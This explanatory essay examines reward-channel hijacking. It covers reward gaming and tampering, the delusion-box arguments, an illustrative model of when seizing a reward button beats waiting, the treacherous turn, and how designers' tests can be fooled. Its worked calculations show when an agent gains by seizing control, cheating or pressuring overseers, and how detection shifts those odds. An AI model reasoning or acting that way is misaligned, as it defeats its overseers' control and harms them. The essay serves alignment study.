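# Reward-channel hijacking: when an agent would seize its own reward instead of waiting for it

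## What is a reward channel, and what choice does the agent face?

A reward channel is whatever delivers an artificial agent's reward, and reward-channel hijacking is when the agent takes control of it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns how to act from a reward signal, a number that scores how well it is doing. A designer (a person, a team or a company) supplies the number to get some task done. An agent that maximises the number can do the task and rely on the designer to reward it, or it can take control of the channel, after which the designer's opinion of its work no longer affects its reward.

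### States, actions and reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, and a learning method adjusts the policy as rewards come in. A robot that collects empty soda cans might get +1 for each can and 0 the rest of the time. A robot learning to leave a maze might get −1 for every step inside, which favours policies that get out fast.

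The agent maximises a total over time. If Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the total, or return, is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ, so γ sets the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future it counts reward. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. If 1 is the largest reward the system can register, no agent can do better than this, and it is also what an agent would collect by fixing its own reward at the maximum from now on.

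The formula doesn't describe the task, so the designer has to choose rewards that an agent can maximise only by doing what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto warn that this can go wrong. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them but lose the game.

### The button and the links behind it

The reward channel is everything between the designer's judgement and the agent's receipt of reward. In a very simple case, the designer mounts a button on a wall, connects it to the agent's reward and presses it when satisfied with the work. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine such a button being used by the programmers of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. Steven Byrnes examines the button plan at length in the 2025 essay *Reward button alignment* and calls it terrible. In Byrnes's version, the agent first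 gets a few presses so that it learns what a press is worth. The designer then gives it a bank account with $100,000 and offers to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from the account and spending a year checking for law-breaking. The test that the designer applies before pressing is the release condition.

Suppose the task is tidying an office. The designer looks at the office through a camera, judges whether it is tidy, and presses a switch if it is. The switch closes a circuit, which sends a pulse along a wire to a computer. A program turns the pulse into a number and stores it in memory, where the learning algorithm reads it. Each link in this chain is a person or a physical object, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with any of them.

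The agent could hang a photograph of a tidy office in front of the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats interference with the information on which reward depends as a separate problem; the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau (2011) is its extreme form. The next link is the designer's judgement, which the agent could influence with threats or drugs. Bill Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has a drawing of an AI performing brain surgery on a human so that the AI is rewarded whether or not it helps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that having a human in the reward loop gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

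The agent's most obvious option is to press the button itself or, as Byrnes suggests, build a robot to press it. It could also send its own pulse through the wire. Tampering with the signal doesn't require cunning. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The agent could also change the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which makes the reward function always return the maximum.

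The remaining link is the number in memory. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for studying such interference. It stores reward in registers, made of blocks that represent a value by some physical property, and the agent can push these blocks around like any other object. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which used REALab for its experiments, describes a register made of two blocks. Pushing one falsifies only the reward at the next step, while pushing the other falsifies every reward that follows. The same difference exists at the other links. An agent that jolts the wire once has tampered with its reward, but an agent that has soldered the wire to a battery has seized the channel, because reward now arrives whatever the designer decides.

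### Gaming and tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent leaves the channel intact but meets the release condition in a way the designer did not intend. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward. Both make the observed reward, which the agent receives, differ from the intended reward, which it would receive if the channel worked as the designer meant.

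OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of gaming. Clark and Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its turns to meet them as they reappeared. The game scored every hit correctly under its rules, and the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

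The standard illustration of tampering is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. The player can then overwrite the score instead of earning points. Everitt and colleagues mark the case as only partially real in their 2021 list because the bug exists, but the learning agent that uses it to set its own score is hypothetical.

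The two cases need different fixes. Awarding points for progress around the course would probably have got the boat out of the lagoon. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* holds that gaming can in principle be solved by improving whatever scores the agent, but lists whether this works in practice among the biggest open questions. No improvement to Super Mario's scoring rules would stop a player who can overwrite the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concludes more generally that nobody can implement an abstract objective perfectly faithfully, because some sequences of actions physically replace the implementation.

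Wireheading, an older name for tampering, goes back to experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains that let them stimulate their own "pleasure center" by pressing a lever. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted and forgot even to eat and sleep, and doctors later saw similar effects in human patients with implanted electrodes. The parallel with the button is close but incomplete, because the experimenters gave the rats the lever. The experiments show what a learner may do once it has direct access to its reward, but not whether a learner without access would try to get it.

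Gaming and tampering sometimes overlap. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, and it closes its eyes. This is gaming because the robot has literally met the condition, and it is also sensor tampering because the robot has cut off the information that the reward depends on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a recent survey of such cases, instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from badly constrained environments, but these categories overlap too. The survey explains that the reward and the environment's limits together specify the task, so an exploit can often count as a fault in either. For the button, a workable test is whether the designer's decision still controls the reward. It does when shoddy work that looks good persuades the designer to press the button, but not when the agent hot-wires the button to deliver reward without that decision.

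### Seizing or waiting

The agent can wait, which means doing the task and relying on the designer to supply the reward, or it can seize the channel. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper about AI systems confined to answering questions, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote that an AI motivated by rewards from humans would come to see seizing the source of those rewards as the most effective way to its goal. Demski and Garrabrant make the same comparison for AIXI, which could get reward by working out what the person at the button wants, but would do better by controlling the button. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use "reward tampering" only for this takeover, in which an AI gains control of the reward mechanism and then gives itself large rewards.

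The worry is older than the 2012 statement. Hibbard traces it to a 2005 book in which Hutter considered whether AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten those humans for more reward. Daniel Dewey wrote in 2011 about agents that alter their environment to raise their reward regardless of whether human goals are achieved. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and released into society, and asks whether it would hack its own reward system, as people take drugs. He answers "likely no", because doing so would kill the robot, leaving it with little reward in the long run. The same list of questions includes whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but Hutter offers no similar reassurance about that.

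Hutter's reply is persuasive for an agent that behaves like the rats and neglects its own upkeep once it is getting reward. It is less persuasive for an agent with a long horizon, which would lose future reward by dying and so has a reason to protect both itself and its reward supply. The reply also depends on which link the agent attacks, because an agent might damage itself by overwriting its own memory but could take the button from a person's hand without harming itself.

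The agent faces this choice more than once. An agent too weak to take the button today loses nothing by working for presses, and it may be strong enough next year. Byrnes expects a button-driven AI to do a lot of useful work until it can manipulate people into pressing the button or seize control in some other way. Demski and Garrabrant add that such a system might behave as intended throughout training while planning to take control after deployment. A long record of honest work for presses is therefore equally consistent with an agent that would never take the button and one that has not yet had a good opportunity.

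All of this concerns an agent that maximises future reward and understands where its reward comes from. Whether training produces such agents is disputed.

### Why the standard model leaves the choice out

Sutton and Barto deliberately leave seizing the reward out of the agent's options in their model. They treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. That usually includes a robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the computation of reward, even though this presumably takes place inside the robot's body, because the computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This stipulation makes the model's reward function a fixed rule that no action can alter, so the agent can get reward only by doing what the rule rewards.

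The assumption that feedback is secure is harmless for many purposes. A program learning chess, for example, has no legal move that edits the result. But Kumar and colleagues observe that the simulated environments researchers use to train and test agents usually copy the structure of the model, including this assumption. If an agent has never tampered with its feedback in such an environment, the reason may be that it had no way to do so.

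Demski and Garrabrant explain the gap with two characters. Alexei, who resembles a textbook agent, plays a video game. He is outside the game's world and interacts with it only through the screen and controller. Emmy, who resembles a robot in an office, lives inside the world she is optimising. She is made of the same material as everything around her, and the parts of her that register reward are objects in that world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that even an abstract reward, such as the score of a board game, has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough can reach that hardware.

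One could try to mend the model by widening the state, so that it records whether the office is tidy and also whether somebody has soldered the wire. Seizure then becomes a possible course of action. Unfortunately it also becomes a flawless performance, since the model still equates the reward that arrives with the task. To describe what has gone wrong, the model needs two rewards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, gives a compact version:

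observed reward = d(intended reward)

Here d is the function the channel applies to the reward on its way to the agent. It is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. While the button is intact, d leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent observes 1 for a tidy office and 0 for an untidy one. Once the agent has soldered the wire, d turns every number into 1, so an untidy office has an intended reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. An agent that maximises intended reward behaves like one that maximises observed reward as long as neither can affect d, but they behave differently when they can.

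The agent, however, sees only the observed reward. In the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the robot in the shower cannot tell whether the shower's high reward is an error, or whether that reward is genuine and the one for baking cakes is the error. They prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case loss of intended reward at least half as large as that of the worst policy. Even an agent that wanted only the intended reward would need some outside information about which parts of its reward channel to trust.

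## When does seizing reward pay better than waiting for it?

An agent that cares only about its observed reward will seize the reward button if it expects more reward from doing so than from waiting. Its choice depends on a few quantities, such as how much reward the designer gives and how likely a seizure is to succeed.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), compared seizing reward with waiting for it for an agent modelled on AIXI. They gave the agent a delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify what it observes. The box stands between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The inner environment returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result.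 At first the program changes nothing. But the observation includes the reward, a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can write a program that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves everything else alone. That program would be the function d in the equation "observed reward = d(intended reward)", written by the agent itself.

The agent does not know at first whether its world contains such a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it would earn without using the box.

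1. Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent gets 1. If it doesn't, the agent gets at least 0. Its expected reward is therefore at least P.
2. Suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent gets r. If it doesn't, the agent gets at most 1. Its expected reward is therefore at most Pr + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − r).
3. Using the box is certainly better once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

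P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time P passes 0.67. If it averages 0.9, the figure is 0.91. With a higher average reward, the agent needs more evidence that the box is there, but only an average of exactly 1 would keep it from ever using the box.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because both bounds favor ignoring the box. The first assumes that an agent that tries to use a non-existent box earns nothing, and the second assumes that an agent that ignores a non-existent box earns the maximum. Under less extreme assumptions, the agent should switch at a lower P. If it expects to earn r from honest work whether or not the box exists, it should switch once P exceeds r, which means 0.5 instead of 0.67 in the first example. If a failed try loses it no reward, any P above zero is enough. This is why Ring and Orseau conclude only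 that the agent uses the box *no later than* the point where P passes 1/(2 − r).

Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates the argument and notes that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as one likes. It adds that the argument works however the agent arrives at its probabilities, so it isn't specific to AIXI. Hibbard also warns that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. This gap hardly matters for the reward-maximiser, since the reasoning compares two averages. The weaker point is the assumption that the box never breaks and nobody can take it away.

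### Four agents, one box

A box that can fake reward can also fake other things. Ring and Orseau applied the same argument to three more agents, which differ from the first only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. Because the agent judges success by its observations, it can use the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.008. The harder the goal, the less evidence the agent needs before it uses the box.

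The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that shows nothing but zeros is easier to predict than the real world, so the agent switches to it as soon as it thinks such a box is more likely than not to exist.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it values observations it could not have predicted. The output of a program it wrote itself can teach it little beyond the fact that it has a box, and using the box hides the inner environment, where there is much more to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker that fully understood its situation would not use the box consistently, and they expect a learning version to end up behaving the same way. It might still try the box now and then to see what the box does.

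*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the argument for this immunity requires a box that cannot generate truly random output and a world that the agent cannot already predict. A box full of random noise would surprise the agent endlessly. Something similar has happened in practice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave agents rewarded for surprise a television showing noise and an action to change the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some agents still eventually turned to the task.

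The knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone because the box can't supply the knowledge it values. Ring and Orseau think that this agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that its values are too specialised to be much use to designers with other purposes. This seems right, because few designers want knowledge for its own sake. A designer who wants a tidy office, for example, would get an agent that studies the office instead of tidying it.

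The reward-maximiser also has an advantage over the two other box users once seizure becomes risky. It changes only the reward number and still sees everything else, so it can notice somebody coming to unplug the box. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see what is happening around them.

### Adding the risk of failure

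Seizing reward generally yields more than waiting when it carries no risk. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves this for an action that is available in every situation and always produces the maximum reward of 1, provided that the expected reward from tasks never exceeds some limit below 1. An agent that spends one step on the task before tampering loses at least the difference between 1 and that limit in expected reward, and gains nothing later to make up for it. Tampering is therefore better at every discount factor, even for an agent that counts only its next reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a simulated example of wireheading and calls it "almost by definition" the most rational course for a reward-maximiser.

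An agent that tries to take a button from its owner may fail, and the designer may then switch it off. The following model adds that risk. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

- Waiting pays an average of w per period. After each period there is a chance h that the arrangement ends, because the designer shuts the agent down, replaces it or stops paying.
- An attempt to seize the channel succeeds with probability p. Success pays 1 per period, with a chance s after each period that the reward ends. Failure pays nothing, then or later.
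- The agent discounts each period of delay by γ, as in the standard model.

A reward due in k periods counts for γᵏ of its face value, and it arrives only if the arrangement has lasted that long, which has probability (1 − h)ᵏ. Adding up all the periods gives the value of waiting:

W = w + wγ(1 − h) + wγ²(1 − h)² + … = w / (1 − γ(1 − h))

By the same sum, a channel in the agent's hands is worth S = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)), so an attempt to seize it is worth pS. Seizing wins when pS exceeds W, which means

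p > w(1 − γ(1 − s)) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Suppose a fairly generous designer sets w = 0.8 and has a 1% chance per period of ending the arrangement, while a seized channel has a 0.1% chance per period of being lost. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 40.2 and a seized channel is worth 91.0. The threshold is 40.2/91.0, or 0.44, so the agent should attempt the seizure if its chance of success is above 44%. With γ = 0.5, the values are 1.58 and 2.00, and the threshold rises to 0.79.

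*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) contains the closest published model. It uses the same formula for waiting, but takeover always succeeds and the agent earns the same reward per step before and after. The agent gains only freedom from shutdown, and it gives up one step's reward and takes a one-off penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, waiting is worth about 50 steps' reward and takeover without a penalty is worth 99, so the agent would accept any penalty below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would accept a penalty of up to 3.74. With γ = 0.5, it would refuse takeover without a penalty even if the chance of shutdown were 50%, because the step's reward it gives up is worth more than the safety it would gain.

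This seems to contradict Africa and Ting, whose agent tampers however short its horizon. The results differ because their agent gains from the first step, whereas Saklakov's makes a sacrifice now to be safer later, which only a patient agent will do. A real seizure could offer both higher and longer-lasting reward, and the illustration includes both.

### What moves the threshold

Each row below changes one thing in the worked case with γ = 0.99.

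| Case | Seizing wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above (w = 0.8, h = 0.01, s = 0.001) | 0.44 |
| Shorter horizon (γ = 0.5) | 0.79 |
| Longer horizon (γ = 0.999) | 0.15 |
| More generous designer (w = 0.95) | 0.52 |
| More reliable designer (h = 0.001) | 0.80 |
| Less reliable designer (h = 0.1) | 0.08 |
| A failed attempt also costs the agent 50 | 0.64 |

Generosity can raise the threshold only to 0.55, because the threshold is proportional to w and w cannot exceed 1. Even a designer who presses the button at every opportunity may one day shut the agent down. Bostrom suggests an agent whose appetite for reward is soon satisfied, which is in effect a way to bring w close to 1 without giving much reward.

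The value of w also depends on the task. The agent collects the reward only when it meets the release condition, so a very hard task lowers w. *Reward button alignment* raises this issue for a plan in which people promise to press an agent's reward button if it solves the technical problem of AI alignment. The agent might find it easier to manipulate the person at the button, or to take the button, than to solve the problem.

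Reliability affects the threshold more. If h falls to 0.001, the same as s, the two denominators cancel and the threshold is w at any horizon. The agent in the delusion-box example that expected r from honest work in either world switches at the same point. Once the designer is more reliable than a seized channel, a long horizon favours waiting. With h = 0 and s = 0.001, the threshold rises from 0.80 at γ = 0.5 to 0.88 at γ = 0.99.

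So patience is dangerous only if seized reward lasts longer than granted reward. Saklakov's conclusion that far-sighted agents have the strongest motive to take over depends on the assumption that takeover permanently ends the risk of shutdown. At the other extreme, Hutter's robot would kill itself by hacking its own reward. In the worked case, if the chance of losing a seized channel is above about 1.5% per period, the threshold rises above 1, so the agent should refuse even a seizure that is certain to succeed. But an agent that can still sense its surroundings can work to reduce that chance, and Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximiser that others can alter behaves like an agent built only to survive.

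A worried designer will shut the agent down sooner, so h is not fixed. Saklakov analyses this as a game in which each side knows the other's incentives. If the agent loses nothing by attempting a takeover, no peaceful outcome is stable, because the human's best response is to strike first. In the illustration, expecting such a strike makes the agent more willing to attempt a takeover. Raising h from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.08, so the agent might now try with a one-in-twelve chance of success. A suspicious designer is therefore safer shutting the agent down promptly than only making a later shutdown more likely, which gives the agent a reason to act first.

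A failed attempt has a price even without any special punishment, because the agent loses the 40.2 it could have expected from waiting. More generally, let F be the value of whatever the agent has left after failing. Seizing wins when

p > (W − F) / (S − F)

A penalty of 50 makes F equal to −50 and raises the threshold to 0.64. If nobody notices the attempt, or the designer does nothing about it, F equals W, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success justifies trying. Even a strong safeguard is therefore a poor deterrent if the agent can try to break it without consequence.

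In a 2025 essay on the conditions under which an AI would seek power, Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction using an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding. If she can't get into the payment system but nobody notices, she loses little, but other kinds of failure would get her caught by the police. Even if she succeeds, she has to leave her normal life and go on the run, so the money is worth less to her than it looks. In the illustration's terms, a seized channel may be worth less than 1 if the agent has to spend its time hiding.

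Carlsmith also has the employee weigh how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she likes her job. A pure reward-maximiser has no such dislikes, so it is harder to deter than most people and possibly than most AI systems. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover assumes a system so powerful that it can hardly fail, so fear of failure doesn't restrain it. Without that assumption, the 
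details of its options matter. In the illustration, as p approaches 1, the penalty for failure stops mattering, and only w, h and s are left to hold the agent back.

The agent's capability therefore matters, mostly because it affects p. A program that can only move a cleaning robot's arms has little chance of taking a guarded button, but one that can write software, earn money and persuade people may have a good chance. Capability can also raise w by improving the agent's honest work, but this effect is limited. In the worked case, no improvement in w can lift the threshold above 0.55, whereas greater capability can raise p past that figure.

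### Why an agent may wait now and seize later

In Saklakov's model, the agent should take over at once or never, because success is certain and what it gives up by taking over never changes. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the agent became more capable over time. Learning systems normally do, and then the best choice is no longer always to take over at once or never.

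Suppose the patient agent in the worked case has a 50% chance of success if it seizes the reward today and will have a 90% chance in 20 periods. Waiting forever is worth 40.2, and seizing today is worth 45.5. Doing honest work for 20 periods and then seizing is worth 68.1, of which 13.3 comes from the work and the rest from the later attempt. The agent should therefore wait 20 periods before seizing, even though its odds are already above the threshold. The inequality only compares seizing today with waiting forever.

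Delaying the attempt is attractive because the agent keeps receiving reward in the meantime and risks little. An agent with a 50% chance of success today gains by postponing the attempt for one period if its chance will improve by even 0.2 percentage points. At 90%, it needs an improvement of about one point because it has more to lose if the designer ends the arrangement first. A failed attempt would also prevent a later one with better odds.

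Bostrom called this kind of change, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong, a "treacherous turn". Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that Bostrom's definition does not require the early good behaviour to be part of a plan. Likewise, a reward-maximiser with a 10% chance of successfully seizing its reward works honestly because it expects more reward that way, and it need not have thought about the future. *Treacherous Turn*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, says one reason for the pattern is that a weak agent prefers to trade with others, while a strong one can get more of what it wants by force.

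Waiting also has risks. The forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait* asks why an AI with its own goal would expect to get another chance, since training might change the goal or the developers might abandon the model for a newer one. The essay suggests that the AI would weigh how fast its goal decays against how fast its odds improve, and that weaker AIs than people usually imagine might therefore make attempts. For a reward-maximiser, the equivalent danger is replacement by a model whose reward it does not count as its own. If the chance of replacement in the example is 10% per period instead of 1%, the 20-period plan is worth only 14.8 and the agent should seize today, even if today's chance of success is 20%.

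Frequently replacing an agent therefore denies it time to become strong, but also encourages it to try to seize its reward early. Most of these early attempts should fail. A designer would probably prefer them to an agent that waits until it is strong, provided that the attempts are visible and do limited damage.

Whether the agent waits depends on what it expects, and its expectations can be wrong. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes this point about a trained system that behaves well only to avoid being modified. Such a system must believe that the threat of modification will eventually end, either because training stops or because the system finds a way to end the threat itself. The system may be deceptive in the same way even if this belief is false.

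### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality compares two options, and an agent can compare only options it has thought of. Carlsmith notes that an AI's search for plans may miss a route to power that it would have liked. An agent that has never connected the button with the wire behind it will wait, even if p would be 0.9. It behaves well only because it hasn't made that connection, and it could stop once it does. There may also be options between waiting and seizing, such as asking for more presses. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would have other ways to pursue its goals, and would probably consider them before a risky takeover.

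The p in the formula is also the agent's own estimate. An agent that believes its chance of success is 50% when it is really 10% will make the attempt and probably fail. Another commenter on the same essay expects the first systems capable of takeover to vary, with some trying too early and others waiting too long, because their training may not have made them good at this judgement. A third replies that any system with more than about a 5% chance of success will probably be quite rational by then. The disagreement matters to the designer because failed attempts by overconfident agents would give a warning that well-calibrated agents would not.

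Good calibration would be hard to learn by practice. A reinforcement learner normally learns an action's value by trying it many times, but if a failed seizure leads to permanent shutdown, it can't learn from the failure. It has to estimate p by reasoning or by testing smaller acts of tampering that the designer might overlook. The formula also treats a 50% chance of 91 as equal to a certain 45.5. This is correct for an agent that maximises expected reward, but a risk-averse agent would want better odds before doing something it could not undo.

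Finally, a trained system may not act in the way that earns it the most reward. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned extra reward for relieving three artificial "needs" that built up over time, and one action reset these needs directly. The extra reward could total at most 0.75 per attempt, and Metoyer calculated that in each of the 200 layouts sampled, an agent could earn more than that by finishing the task. The best plan was to use the reset once or twice and then go to the goal.

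With the reset action available, the agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say they chose tampering over work. With a penalty of 0.01 for each press of the reset, they learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they learned it in all 20. In a simplified version of the grid, a perfect reward-maximiser would stop pressing at a penalty of about 0.011. Metoyer tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty the trained agents needed to learn the task reliably may be close to 0.011 or several times higher.

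## How can the designer's conditions for giving reward be gamed?

Suppose the designer guards the reward button so well that no agent can reach it, and presses it only when the work passes a test. The agent can then get reward only by passing the test, but it still has no reason to prefer doing the intended work to passing in some other way. The designer therefore depends on how well the test distinguishes the two.

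### Measures, evidence and inspectors

Designers rarely test for the goal itself, because something that usually accompanies it is easier to observe. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper on confined AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider tying an AI's goal to a proxy such as the Dow Jones average, an index of share prices at thirty large American companies. The index is presumably attractive because it holds up only if much else does too, including customers, courts and a working economy. They object that an AI in charge could keep the index running and publish a high figure whatever had happened to the people who used to buy the shares. The index and human prosperity have moved together under the conditions in which people have traded shares so far, but a powerful enough AI could change those conditions.

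Even when the condition names the right outcome, the designer has to judge from evidence whether it has been met, and the agent may control what that evidence shows. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, so that from the human observer's angle it seemed to have succeeded. An office-tidying agent could similarly push the mess behind a desk, out of the camera's view.

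The agent can also mislead the people who judge whether it has earned the reward. If people promise to press the button for a solution to AI alignment, as in *Reward button alignment*, the AI might produce a plan that convinces them but wouldn't work. Experts already disagree strongly about what a good plan would look like, and outsiders find it very hard to tell who is right. One possible remedy is a debate, in which one copy of the AI proposes a plan, another attacks it, and the more convincing copy gets the reward. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that it would work, because both copies would gain from controlling the reward buttons and so have a reason to cooperate against the judge.

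Pressure on the designer is harder to classify as gaming or seizure. An agent that runs the payroll might hint that salaries will be late unless somebody presses the reward button. As in gaming, the designer still decides whether to give the reward, but as in seizure, the decision no longer depends on the quality of the work.

### The billion-dollar contract

Byrnes's contract shows how well a careful designer can guard against such tricks. The designer gives the agent $100,000 and promises to press the button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account. During that year the designer looks for law-breaking or other "funny business", which the designer alone interprets. The agent should ask in advance if it is unsure what counts.

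Withdrawing the money protects against a forged bank statement, because the designer ends up holding the money. The delay gives time for lawsuits, police investigations and public complaints, so the designer doesn't have to discover every fraud personally. The designer's discretion covers loopholes, because the designer can still refuse to reward an agent that finds a scheme no law forbids. Byrnes argues that the designer would need only competent lawyers and accountants, not any special skill at supervising AI.

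A one-year check catches quick harms much better than slow ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a kind of harm has a constant chance of being discovered each month. If half of all cases surface within three months, the check catches 94% of them, but if half take more than five years, it catches only 13%. The agent can also choose among schemes that would earn the billion, and it should prefer those whose harm appears late. The check will therefore catch a smaller share of the harm the agent does than of harms in general.

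The designer's discretion over the reward doesn't prevent behavior that the designer fails to notice or doesn't mind. For example, a designer who cares about the money may overlook legal harm to strangers. Because the reward depends on the designer's opinion, the agent also has as much reason throughout the year to influence that opinion as to earn the $1 billion. Byrnes excludes the worst strategies by assuming that the agent cannot yet brainwash the designer, steal the button, kidnap the designer's children or send copies of itself across the internet. He concedes that this assumption is rather implausible for an AI that can make $1 billion by itself, and suggests extra precautions or a smaller task, such as building a successful app.

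The contract also has no penalty for cheating except withholding the reward. Suppose honest business has a 5% chance of reaching $1 billion, fraud has a 40% chance, and the checks catch four frauds in five. Fraud then earns the reward 8% of the time, which is still better than honest business. The checks would have to catch more than seven frauds in eight to make honest business the better choice. An agent that expects honest work to fail, as it usually will when the target is a billion dollars, therefore has little to lose by cheating.

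### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that no amount of optimisation would turn against the goal. They compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the first and J₂(π) its expected return under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

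J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while making the true result worse. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can raise the proxy score in any way without making the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The proxy may give equal reward to outcomes the owner values differently, but it never gives more reward to the outcome the owner values less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic (worth 1 to the owner) than for cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2).

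A proxy that ignores differences in value can likewise be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy then never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues draw the rough lesson that a proxy can leave out details only if all of them together matter less than any detail it includes.

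All these cases assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The first safe proxy is no longer safe if a policy can choose at random whether to clean. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, so it ranks the first higher, even though the first is worth 0.5 to the owner and the second is worth 1.

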